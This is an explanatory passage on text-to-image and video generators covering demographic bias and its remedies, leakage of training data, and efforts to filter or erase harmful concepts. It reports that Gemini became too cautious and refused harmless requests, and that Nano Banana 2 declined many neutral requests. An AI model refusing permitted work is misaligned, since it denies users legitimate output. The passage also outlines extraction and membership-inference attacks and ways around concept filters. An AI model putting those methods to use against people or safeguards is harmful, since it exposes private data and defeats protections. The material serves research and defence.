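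Naming the desired attribute in a prompt doesn't always override a model's stereotype. Dai's team wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts for the same scene, one neutral, one asking for the stereotype and one asking for its opposite. They kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image, an open model, tended towards the stereotype by default, so the benchmark can't show how common these defaults are. In the scenes with the strongest default, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but 54% of requests for its opposite. For example, it drew a man every time it was asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

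Video generators show the same biases. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) used 3,660 short clips from OpenAI's Sora to measure how closely the clips for each occupation or award resembled clips of men and women, and of Black and white people. Across 17 occupations, the association with men correlated at 0.93 with the actual share of men in the job. Jobs with a larger share of men were generally more associated with men in Sora's clips, but the correlation can't show whether Sora exaggerated the differences. In a small case study of Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1, *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found bias in dialogue and sound as well as in the pictures. Speech generators also show disparities between accents and dialects.

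Audits of gender also tend only to count the people shown, but Tang and colleagues examined what those people do. When the prompt specified the bystander's sex, male bystanders helped in 61.5% of the images and female bystanders in 55.6%. A generator with balanced demographics could still show men rescuing women more often than the reverse.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to rebalance the training data by adding or repeating images of underrepresented groups. This changes what the model learns, so it also protects people who download the weights. But it requires retraining, and someone has to label the people in the training images, which brings its own problems. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, and balancing them across 146 occupations would require enough images for each of 3,504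 combinations. Developers can also accidentally undo the rebalancing by filtering out explicit images, since this may change which people remain in the data.

Fine-tuning towards a target distribution takes fewer resources. The developer generates a batch of images of, say, doctors, uses a classifier to estimate the shares of men and women, and adjusts the weights to bring those shares closer to the target. A penalty keeps the images from drifting too far from the original model's. The developer has to choose the target explicitly, and the model also learns the classifier's mistakes. Tang's team left the weights unchanged and instead learned an extra piece of prompt from examples in which different groups behave alike. On two open models, this reduced differences in behavior between groups more than an ethical instruction in the prompt did, and largely preserved image quality.

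An engineer can also intervene during sampling by extending the guidance formula. For each image, the service picks "woman" or "man" at random, with the probabilities it wants, and adds a third term that pushes the image towards that description a:

used noise estimate = e(x) + g[e(x,c) − e(x)] + h[e(x,a) − e(x)]

The parameter h sets the strength of the push. The service can change the target at any time without any training, but the network must make three estimates per step instead of two, which is 50% more computation. The method also requires a model that exposes its separate estimates, which FLUX Dev, for example, does not.

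A related method shifts the prompt's vectors before sampling begins. Dai and colleagues tested this method and prompt rewriting, and found that the main difficulty was identifying what to correct. When they gave the system the stereotype that a prompt evoked, the best configurations raised a combined score for bias and faithfulness to the prompt by up to 9.5 points. When the system had to look up the stereotype in a database, the gain was at most 2.9 points. This is a serious limitation because a deployed service always has to look up the stereotype.

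Prompt rewriting requires the fewest resources and works on any model. A language model or a simple rule adds words to the user's request before the generator receives it, so "a doctor" becomes "a South Asian woman doctor". *KG-FairDiff* (2026) guides such rewrites with a database of known stereotypes. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for making the people in DALL·E 2's images more diverse. Many outsiders suspected that it worked by adding words to prompts, according to Luccioni and colleagues. Bianchi's team saw a range of skin tones when they asked DALL·E for occupations, but when they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the disabled person appeared to be listening to someone else.

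Rewriting prompts can make a skew worse if it shifts the output for every prompt in the same direction. Sun and colleagues added a general instruction against bias to their Sora prompts, and the clips became more associated with women and Black people in every occupation. This reduced the skew for jobs whose clips had been associated with white men, but it strengthened the stereotype for janitors and postal workers, whose clips were already associated with Black people. A service's operators need to know the starting distribution for each prompt before they decide which way to shift it.

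Some systems avoid misrepresenting social groups by not generating an image at all. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of Dai and colleagues' neutral requests, mostly those related to race, religion and profession. It had the lowest stereotype score of the four models tested, but the score covers only the images it returned.

### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to draw people. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943, and of US senators from the 1800s as Black and Native American women. Google suspended images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He wrote that the model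 had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish the exact mechanism, but outside researchers suspected that the system was adding ethnic terms to users' prompts. Google began restoring the feature to paying users in late August, with a new model.

Raghavan also defended the original aim, arguing that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone to be of one ethnicity. Leaving the model alone isn't neutral either, as Balestrio's 96% figure shows. The model has to draw some face, and a company with users worldwide has good reason not to want a white one nearly every time.

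Besides the historical errors, critics objected that the system had changed users' requests without telling them, so people could not tell which parts of a picture reflected their own words. Many conservatives thought the company was imposing its politics on its customers. Others found it offensive to show Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms. There is also a legal objection in the United States to making such balancing compulsory. Mucher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and they warn that a public body that required demographic targets from an AI supplier might be compelling speech. This objection doesn't prevent a company from choosing its own targets.

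The Gemini episode is strong evidence against rewriting prompts without regard to context, but weak evidence against rewriting "a doctor". History limits who should appear in a picture of a German soldier in 1943, while a request for a doctor leaves that open. A service could rewrite only open requests, show users the rewritten prompt and let them turn rewriting off. Testers would then need one set of prompts where a range of people is appropriate and another where history or the user's own words determine who should appear, because Gemini would have scored excellently on the first set alone.

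## Do the models give away private training data?

The models sometimes leak training data, though rarely in tests so far, and mostly images that appear many times in the training set. Researchers measure two kinds of leak. In extraction, someone gets the model to produce a near copy of a training image. In membership inference, someone who already has an image works out whether it was in the training set. Even that yes-or-no answer can do harm. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that anyone who learns that a patient's record helped train a model for a particular disease can infer that the patient probably has the disease.

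Extraction works only on images the model has memorised, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model has memorised nothing. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that models memorise some of their training data and not the rest. Memorisation of an image can also be partial. *TACO* (2026) distinguishes local memorisation from global memorisation, in which the model reproduces the whole image, including its layout and often its fine detail.

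### The 2023 extraction study

The best-known measurement comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023), which mainly targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model whose 160 million training images were public. The researchers expected the model to memorise images it had seen repeatedly, so they looked for near-duplicates by comparing the images' CLIP vectors. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all.

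Two images generated from different random noise normally look different, even with the same prompt. The researchers therefore flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical, and compared the flagged images with the training set. They counted a match when this distance was 0.15 or less:

distance = √[sum of (generated value − original value)² / number of values]

Distances are calculated from pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. Given the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, the model returned her portrait at a distance of 0.031 from the original. The definition is deliberately strict and excluded a new, recognisable picture of Barack Obama because it wasn't close to any single photograph. Fabricated images of real people can still do harm, though.

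Of the 350,000 targeted images, 94, or about 1 in 3,700, met the threshold. Near copies that the researchers identified by eye brought the total to 109, or about 1 in 3,200. The targets made up 0.2% of the training set and were the images most likely to leak, so the rate for a randomly chosen training image is probably much lower. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

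A low average rate can still matter because the risk varies so much between images. Roughly 60 of the extracted images (about 58%) were photographs of a recognisable person. Under the flagging rule, at least 2% of the images generated from each of those captions were near-identical, so someone who runs such a caption 50 times has at least a 64% chance of getting a copy (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An attacker needs to know the caption or something close to it, though for a portrait the person's name may be enough. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods generally relied on such outside information.

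On the other hand, a photograph that appears 100 times in a public dataset is hardly secret, so these leaks probably did little harm to the privacy of the people shown. The more worrying result came from Google's original Imagen, which was not available to the public. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 training images that were least like the others, and Imagen reproduced three of them, each of which appeared only once in its training data. The same approach failed on Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 images. LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, also includes medical images of several patients that someone released online by mistake.

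Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues attribute its higher rate to a larger network, longer training and a smaller dataset. Part of the difference may come from how the images were selected, since the top 1,000 are a more extreme group than the top 350,000.

### Newer designs, video and music

Autoregressive image models, which generate an image token by token, may leak more training data than diffusion models. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested several models trained on ImageNet, a public research set of labelled photographs. For each model, they picked the 5,000 training images whose tokens it predicted best, then gave it the opening tokens of each image and let it complete the rest. VAR-d30, which has 2.1 billion parameters, reproduced 698 of the images. RAR-XXL reproduced 36,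 and MAR-H, which uses a small diffusion module to generate its tokens, reproduced five. They could not extract any images from smaller versions of these models.

The 698 images are 14% of the candidates, but this can't be compared with 1 in 3,700. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched the whole training set for the most likely candidates and supplied part of each picture, which an attacker would already need to have. The models also take class labels instead of written prompts. The results are a good reason to test the autoregressive generators in chat products, but they don't show how much those generators leak.

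In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested four open text-to-video models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public training set. Depending on the model, between 3.8% and 20.2% of the outputs contained a frame that copied a training frame. The prompts were chosen to cause copying, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The threshold for a copy was also looser than that of Kowalczuk and colleagues (a similarity of 0.4 instead of 0.75 on the same copy-detection measure). One of the models, ModelScope, is built on Stable Diffusion and reproduced some of the images that Stable Diffusion had memorized. With prompts known to trigger copying in image models, 15.4% of ModelScope's videos contained a copy of a training image.

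Chen and colleagues measured motion separately because a person's gait can identify them. They compared how each pixel moved from frame to frame, ignoring still shots and camera pans, and found copied motion in 19% to 33% of the text-to-video outputs. Their examples include a waving flag and a plane flying over a road sign, so the study doesn't show that anyone could recognise a person from the copied motion.

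Less is known about audio. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), few developers of music models measure memorisation, and copying becomes more common as training sets shrink. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) cites evidence that MusicGen, a music generator, reproduces exact or nearly exact fragments when prompted with training samples. In a more reassuring audit, described in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), researchers gave a music generator the inputs it had received in training and found only one copied recording that the system's own attribution record had missed. This work concerns music and copyright more than private speech, where a leak could expose a person's voice and what they said.

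### Was this image in the training set?

The simplest membership test adds noise to an image, has the model estimate that noise and measures the error. If the error is unusually small, the tester guesses that the image was in the training set. The test needs a moderate amount of noise, because too little makes the task easy for any image and too much makes it hard for every image. Nasr and colleagues used a stronger version, which compares the model's error with the errors of other models trained with and without the image.

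*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) identified two flaws in many of the tests behind early results on diffusion models, which had looked alarming. Some tests used models that had trained for hundreds of passes over a small dataset, whereas large generators may train on each image only once or twice. Others took the training images from one dataset and the comparison images from another, so a classifier could separate them without using the generator. Liang and You built such a classifier, and it beat every attack they tried on the flawed tests. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found the same problem in published tests of other large models.

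The dataset mismatch also affects *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic membership study of text-to-video models. The table gives the share of training items each test caught when it wrongly flagged about 1% of items not used in training.

| Study | Model | Comparison items | Training items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Small diffusion models, trained for many passes | Same dataset | 71% |
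| Liang and You | Stable Diffusion 1.5, error-based tests | Different dataset | 21% to 31% |
| Liang and You | Stable Diffusion 1.5, error-based tests | Same source | 1.3% to 1.6% |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | VAR-d30, autoregressive | Same dataset | 95% |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Most exposed diffusion model | Same dataset | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Three video models, using only their outputs | Different dataset | 5% to 62% |

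On comparable data, the error-based tests did barely better than chance on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) explains that a small error is weak evidence that an image was in the training data, because a model that generalises well also denoises images it has never seen. The high figure for VAR-d30 is harder to dismiss. Kowalczuk and colleagues had designed their attack for autoregressive models, which might have made the comparison unfair, so they also ran the same basic test on both types. It beat chance on the autoregressive models but not on the diffusion models. *ICAS* (2025) also found that models of VAR's type, which generate an image from coarse to fine, are especially vulnerable.

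Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) got better results on Stable Diffusion with a method that needs only the generated images (*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*). They reword an image's caption in several ways, generate images from the new captions, and measure how close these stay to the original. A training image outscored a comparison image about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a false positive rate of 5%, the method identified 14% to 18% of training images. If one in eleven tested images came from the training set, roughly three-quarters of the images it flagged would be false positives.

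Testing several images together gives stronger evidence, however. When Qi and colleagues tested sets of 30, the figure rose from 66% to more than 95%. The test would therefore be far more reliable for a photo agency checking whether a developer had used its archive than for a person checking a single portrait. The researchers also reported success on DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini, but outsiders can't confirm which images these models were trained on because they don't have the training lists.

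### Removing duplicates and stopping earlier

Since duplicates account for most known copying, removing them is the obvious first step. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and retrained the model. The number of training images it reproduced in about a million attempts fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect on models like Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely tied to duplication. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, still obtained near copies from newer systems, including some with deduplicated training data. Many were what he calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training image but vary in some parts. Deduplication also doesn't protect an unusual image that appears only once, like the three from Imagen.

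Stopping training earlier also helps, at least in small experiments. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. Good new faces appeared after about 100,000 training steps, however many images were in the set. Copying began later, at a point that grew in proportion to the number of training images, n:

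steps before copying begins ≈ 300 × n

With 1,000 images, copying would begin at about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 at about 3 million. A developer who stops between the two points gets good images without copies. The researchers' explanation is that the network first learns a smooth pattern common to the whole dataset, and only much later the irregularities that belong to individual training images. (The constant 300 applies to one network size, and larger networks reached both points sooner.)

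The error on images kept out of training is a better guide to when to stop training than image quality, which stays about the same as copying begins. In these experiments, that error started to rise before copies appeared, while the error on the training images kept falling.

But a stopping point that suits the dataset as a whole can be too late for a repeated image. Liang and You say Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for a single pass over its data. If version 1.4 trained similarly, it still trained 100 times on any image with 100 copies in the dataset. Early stopping therefore works best after deduplication.

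### Catching copies during sampling

A hosted service can also look for memorisation while it generates. When a prompt triggers a memorised image, the prompt's term in the guidance formula, e(x,c) − e(x), is unusually large, because the prompt steers the result towards the same picture from any starting noise. Chen and colleagues adapted this signal to video. Averaged over all 50 sampling steps, it ranked a copied video above an original one 97.8% of the time for content and 93.3% for motion. After a single step, which took 0.7 seconds, the figures were 89.2% and 81.4%. If the signal is high, the service can stop generating and ask for a different prompt. Like other guidance-based safeguards, this requires a model that makes separate estimates with and without the prompt.

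Other methods steer the output away from a copy instead of blocking it. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, did this for two image architectures and reduced both full and template copying while matching or exceeding the image quality of earlier methods. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) reports less copying of training audio with no serious loss of sound quality. For autoregressive models, Kowalczuk and colleagues tried adding noise to the outputs, but for VAR and RAR this protected the training data only with a large loss in performance.

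None of these methods removes the memorised image from the weights, so they don't help against an attacker who has downloaded a fine-tuned model shared online, as *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) notes.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one image can affect the trained model. For every set of possible results:

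P(result with the image) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget (smaller is more private) and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of images outside the training set can catch at most about 2.7% of training images, ignoring δ. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) describes DP-SGD, the usual way to provide this guarantee. At each training step, the developer limits how much any one image can change the weights, then adds random noise to the update.

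This noise can ruin the model. When Nasr and colleagues tried DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, training failed even with ε at around 50. At that setting e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee would have been meaningless anyway. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that DP-SGD weakened membership attacks but severely damaged the model's usefulness. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that images contain so many values that the noise easily overwhelms the signal, and that private training also takes more computation. The two main alternatives it describes are using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning and using Private Evolution, which requires no training. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD protects only the fine-tuning images, not those the model learned from earlier. The guarantee also weakens when images are repeated. If someone's portrait appears 100 times, its privacy budget is 100ε, so developers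 need to remove duplicates here too.

### Filtering out personal data

A model can't memorise personal data that is removed before training, but finding all of it in a large dataset is difficult. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited CommonPool, a large image dataset collected from the web, and found faces that the dataset's face detection had missed, along with résumés, names, email addresses and credit card details. Even a detector with 99% recall would miss a million faces in a dataset with 100 million. The audit didn't test a model trained on CommonPool, so it can't show how many of these items a generator would reproduce.

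## Can a model be made unable to produce harmful content?

Developers can make a generator much less likely to produce harmful content, but no method has reliably made a useful generator unable to produce it. They can filter the data before training or use concept removal afterwards. Both methods affect harmless images too, and neither is very robust in open-weight models.

### Filtering the training data

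Associations in the training data carry over into the images. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the word "body" preceded by the adjective for each of 50 countries. More than 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. Of the 100 training images closest to "Japanese body", 90% were also explicit.

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2. Its engineers defined each category, collected a few hundred images that fitted the definition and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a classifier on them. They then improved the classifier by having people label more images. To reduce false positives, they chose images that it had flagged. To find harmful images that it missed, they searched the dataset for images similar to known examples it tended to get wrong.

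The engineers set the final threshold to favour recall because they reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later but will struggle to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE that differed only in whether the training data had been filtered. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent content, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering might also be biased.

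OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. A further classifier looked at each image and estimated the probability that it came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. The method only restores the balance of the original data, so if a generator trained on that data draws too few female executives, one trained on the reweighted data will too.

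OpenAI later loosened its filters. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. The company could rely on other safeguards, such as ChatGPT's refusals, to stop some harmful requests.

Filters that have nothing to do with safety can also skew a dataset. Many developers use CLIP to score how well images match their captions, then discard the poor matches. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited this practice on CommonPool and found that it excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured Western countries. Some of these groups were underrepresented before filtering.

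### The LAION-5B audit

LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion web images, with their captions, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained on parts of it. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, tried to filter out child sexual abuse material before publishing the list in 2022.

Thiel audited the dataset while at the Stanford Internet Observatory and published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He compared its images with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find more candidates for outside organisations to verify. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside parties had confirmed 1,008. That is about one confirmed image per 5.8 million links.

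LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from two child protection organisations, and with more from Thiel, so that its staff never had to open a suspected image (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outsiders had confirmed. About 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions remain. LAION offers them in two versions, and the stricter one also leaves out most sexual content.

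The amount of abuse material in the original dataset is disputed. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) said thousands more such images were likely, because Thiel had examined only a subset of the files. LAION rejects such extrapolations and calls 2,236 links an upper limit, because many of them are probably dead. But that limit covers only material the organisations already knew about, and LAION used hashes that match only identical files, so a resized copy of a known image could have been missed. LAION concluded that current filters alone aren't reliable enough for datasets of this size.

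Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing those models where feasible. By September 2024, Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

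According to the report, the abuse images probably had some effect on the models, but their number wasn't enough to establish a large effect, because a model can also combine concepts it learned separately.

### Harmful combinations of harmless concepts

A generator can draw a green banana without having seen one, because it learns the colour and the fruit from different pictures. Users value this ability, but it limits what filtering the training data can achieve. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on legal adult sexual content may be able to combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse images. To prevent this, the developer has to remove at least one of these legal kinds of material as well as any abuse images. Child safety organisations recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google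 have pledged to follow their recommendations.

Removing a broader concept gives more protection but also prevents more harmless uses. Nichol and colleagues filtered images of people out of the training data for their public version of GLIDE. Afterwards they could not get it to generate any images of people, harmful or harmless, and few users today would want a generator with that limitation.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the narrower approach of removing only images of children from the training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned images, and the best found 94% of the images that showed children. If 5% of a billion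 images show children, such a detector would leave 3 million images of children in the dataset.

They then trained models from scratch on filtered data. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but at most 12 prompts were enough to get it with high probability. The filtered models also handled some innocent requests worse. They were less likely to draw a playground when asked for one, and less likely to show a young woman when asked for a "woman" or "mother". Glasses are a small addition to a face, so the real harm may be harder to combine than the stand-in, and if so, the study understates how much filtering protects. But later studies, cited by Creţu and colleagues, found that Stable Diffusion 2 could still generate explicit content even though its developers had left out images with high scores for it.

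### Steering or changing a trained model

Retraining a large model on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to suppress a concept in an existing model. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods into fine-tuning, steering during sampling, and closed-form editing, which calculates new weights directly.

Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, steers during sampling and leaves the weights alone. It adds a third noise estimate, e(x,u), to the usual guidance formula, where u is a written description of unwanted content:

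used noise estimate = e(x) + g{e(x,c) − e(x) − m[e(x,u) − e(x)]}

Suppose that for one number in the latent the blank estimate is 0.2, the prompted estimate is 0.5 and the guidance strength g is 3. Ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. If the estimate for the unwanted description is 0.6 and m is 0.5, the result is 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5, which removes two-thirds of the change that ordinary guidance would have made. The method sets m separately for each number, and sets it to zero where the prompt isn't moving the image towards the unwanted content. It can also start a few steps into generation, which preserves the overall composition.

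The default description is a list of 20 terms such as "hate", "nudity" and "blood", and an operator can edit it without retraining the model. The steering only works if the model has learned what the terms look like. Heavy data filtering could therefore weaken it, since a model trained on few examples of blood has a poorer representation of what to avoid.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, which puts a similar push into the weights. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes another copy. Whenever the prompt names the unwanted concept c, the model being trained has to match this target, which comes from the frozen copy:

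target = e(x) − n[e(x,c) − e(x)]

Here n sets how strongly the model avoids the concept. If the blank estimate is 0.2, the original model's estimate for the concept is 0.8 and n is 1, the target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4. This is as far below the blank estimate as the original estimate was above it. Ordinary guidance then amplifies the effect. If the blank estimate stays at 0.2, a guidance strength of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −1.6. Sampling needs no third estimate, and a user can't switch the change off by editing the sampling code.

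Closed-form editing changes the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. These layers multiply each word's vector by a matrix. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) looks for a new matrix W that treats the vector t of an unwanted term like the vector r of a harmless replacement, for example "Van Gogh" like "art", while treating other words k as the old matrix W₀ did:

error = sum over removed terms of |Wt − W₀r|² + sum over kept words of |Wk − W₀k|²

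The edit has an exact solution, as fitting a straight line to points does, so it takes seconds. The engineer has to list the words to remove, which is easy when the target is a painter and hard when it is violence.

Since 2024, researchers have also adapted preference training, a standard method for chat models, to make image generators safer. The training data pairs an acceptable image with a harmful one for the same prompt. For a prompt about a battle, the acceptable image might show soldiers advancing and the harmful one a mutilated body. The training program adds noise to both images and compares the model's error on each with that of a frozen copy. It then adjusts the weights so that the model improves on the acceptable image relative to the harmful one. For example, the model has learned the preference if its error falls from 0.30 to 0.25 on the acceptable image and rises from 0.30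 to 0.40 on the harmful one.

Pairs can teach distinctions that no list of words captures, such as how much blood is too much. But someone has to make and label them, and the model may not extend the preference to subjects that the pairs don't cover. *TILDE* (2026) warns that training a model to maximise a single score for avoiding a concept can also narrow its harmless output to a small range of safe images.

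Concept erasure methods with similar scores can affect the model quite differently. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that some steer the model away from a concept, while others destroy its ability to produce it. The first kind leaves more of the knowledge in the weights, and the second is more likely to damage whatever the concept shares with harmless concepts.

### How much of the concept remains?

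In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They removed 33 concepts one at a time, including celebrities, art styles, cartoon characters and three kinds of unsafe content, and wrote about 10,000 prompts for each. To measure damage to related concepts, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to each removed concept and checked whether the model could still draw them. The table shows results for five of the methods. Its image quality column uses a standard measure of how much a model's images differ statistically from real photographs, so lower scores are better.

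| Method | Removed concept appears, all categories | Removed concept appears, unsafe content | Related words drawn correctly | Image quality (lower is better) | Time to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 59% | 13.2 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23% | 34% | 50% | 16.6 | None |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 14% | 34% | 26% | 14.5 | 106 minutes |
| UCE | 25% | 60% | 54% | 13.8 | 6 seconds |
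| Receler (fine-tuning of an added module) | 9% | 27% | 32% | 15.2 | 100 minutes |
| Selective Amnesia (fine-tuning) | 17% | 33% | 13% | 32.6 | 500 hours |

All seven methods did well on celebrities, who appeared in fewer than 10% of images afterwards, and much worse on unsafe content. Moon and colleagues suggest that this is because so many different words can lead to an unsafe image. Part of the difference may also come from Q16, the classifier they used to detect unsafe images, which had a false positive rate of about 29% on the images labelled by Qu and colleagues. If that rate was similar here, many of the images still flagged as unsafe after the better methods could be false alarms.

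UCE's effectiveness depends heavily on how broad the target concept is. In this benchmark, it barely reduced unsafe content, from 65% to 60%. But when Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used it to remove only nudity in *Erasure or Erosion?*, it succeeded on 93.5% of 200 prompts from I2P. A nudity test alone is therefore not enough to support a developer's claim that a method "removes unsafe content".

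Concept erasure also often fails in tests on ordinary objects. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six methods with 5,056 prompts and found that removed objects still appeared in 23% to 34% of images, down from about 92%. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five methods on 206 concepts, with prompts of varying difficulty. MACE, which combines closed-form editing with fine-tuning, kept a removed object out of 98.6% of images on the easiest prompts but only 70.5% on the hardest, so a test with only easy prompts would overstate how well it works.

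### What happens to harmless images?

Removing a concept from a model tends to make the model worse at drawing similar things. Moon and colleagues removed the yellow cartoon character Pikachu, then tested whether the model could still draw a banana. The original model succeeded in eight of ten attempts, the model edited with Erased Stable Diffusion in two, and the model edited with Receler in only one. The model edited with MACE could draw bananas, but in the wrong colour. Wei and colleagues measured the same effect more broadly. After editing with MACE, the model still drew 91.6% of randomly chosen objects but only 79.4% of objects similar to the removed one, such as a motorbike after the removal of "bicycle". The original model scored about 94% on both.

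Saha and colleagues found much larger losses. Across their six methods, the success rate for objects that should have survived fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. For MACE it was about 57%, far below what Wei and colleagues found. The prompts probably explain much of the gap, because Saha and colleagues often specified size, colour and material, as in "a small red wooden car". They also found that properties of the removed object spread to other things in the picture. After "couch" was removed, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

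Overall image quality is a poor guide to this kind of damage. Wei and colleagues found that most methods preserved image quality. In tests by Moon and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion lost little image quality but failed on most related words. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which examines effects on other concepts, concludes that current methods do not adequately preserve the model's quality.

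Komaei Koma and colleagues used 17 methods to try to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested whether the model could still follow harmless prompts with several parts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". Six methods removed nudity from all 200 test images, but four of these lowered the model's average score for composing images by 37% to 84%. One method tended to put a generic figure in the centre regardless of the prompt. A method called FMN lowered the composition score by only 3.5% but removed nudity from just 32% of images.

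Komaei Koma and colleagues describe this as a consistent trade-off, but their results include exceptions. ResAlign-u removed nudity from every image, and its composition score fell by 2.8%. ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of images with no average loss in composition, though it got worse at placing objects correctly. Both did somewhat worse on rewritten prompts that asked for the same scenes without nudity. A perfect score on 200 images is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Still, these two methods show that a developer can remove one well-defined concept from a model without severely damaging it.

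Concept removal can also add to representational harm. Wei and colleagues measured how much more closely images of "a person" resembled images of men than of women. When they removed concepts with Erased Stable Diffusion, this gap more than doubled for four of the five categories of concepts, although it remained small.

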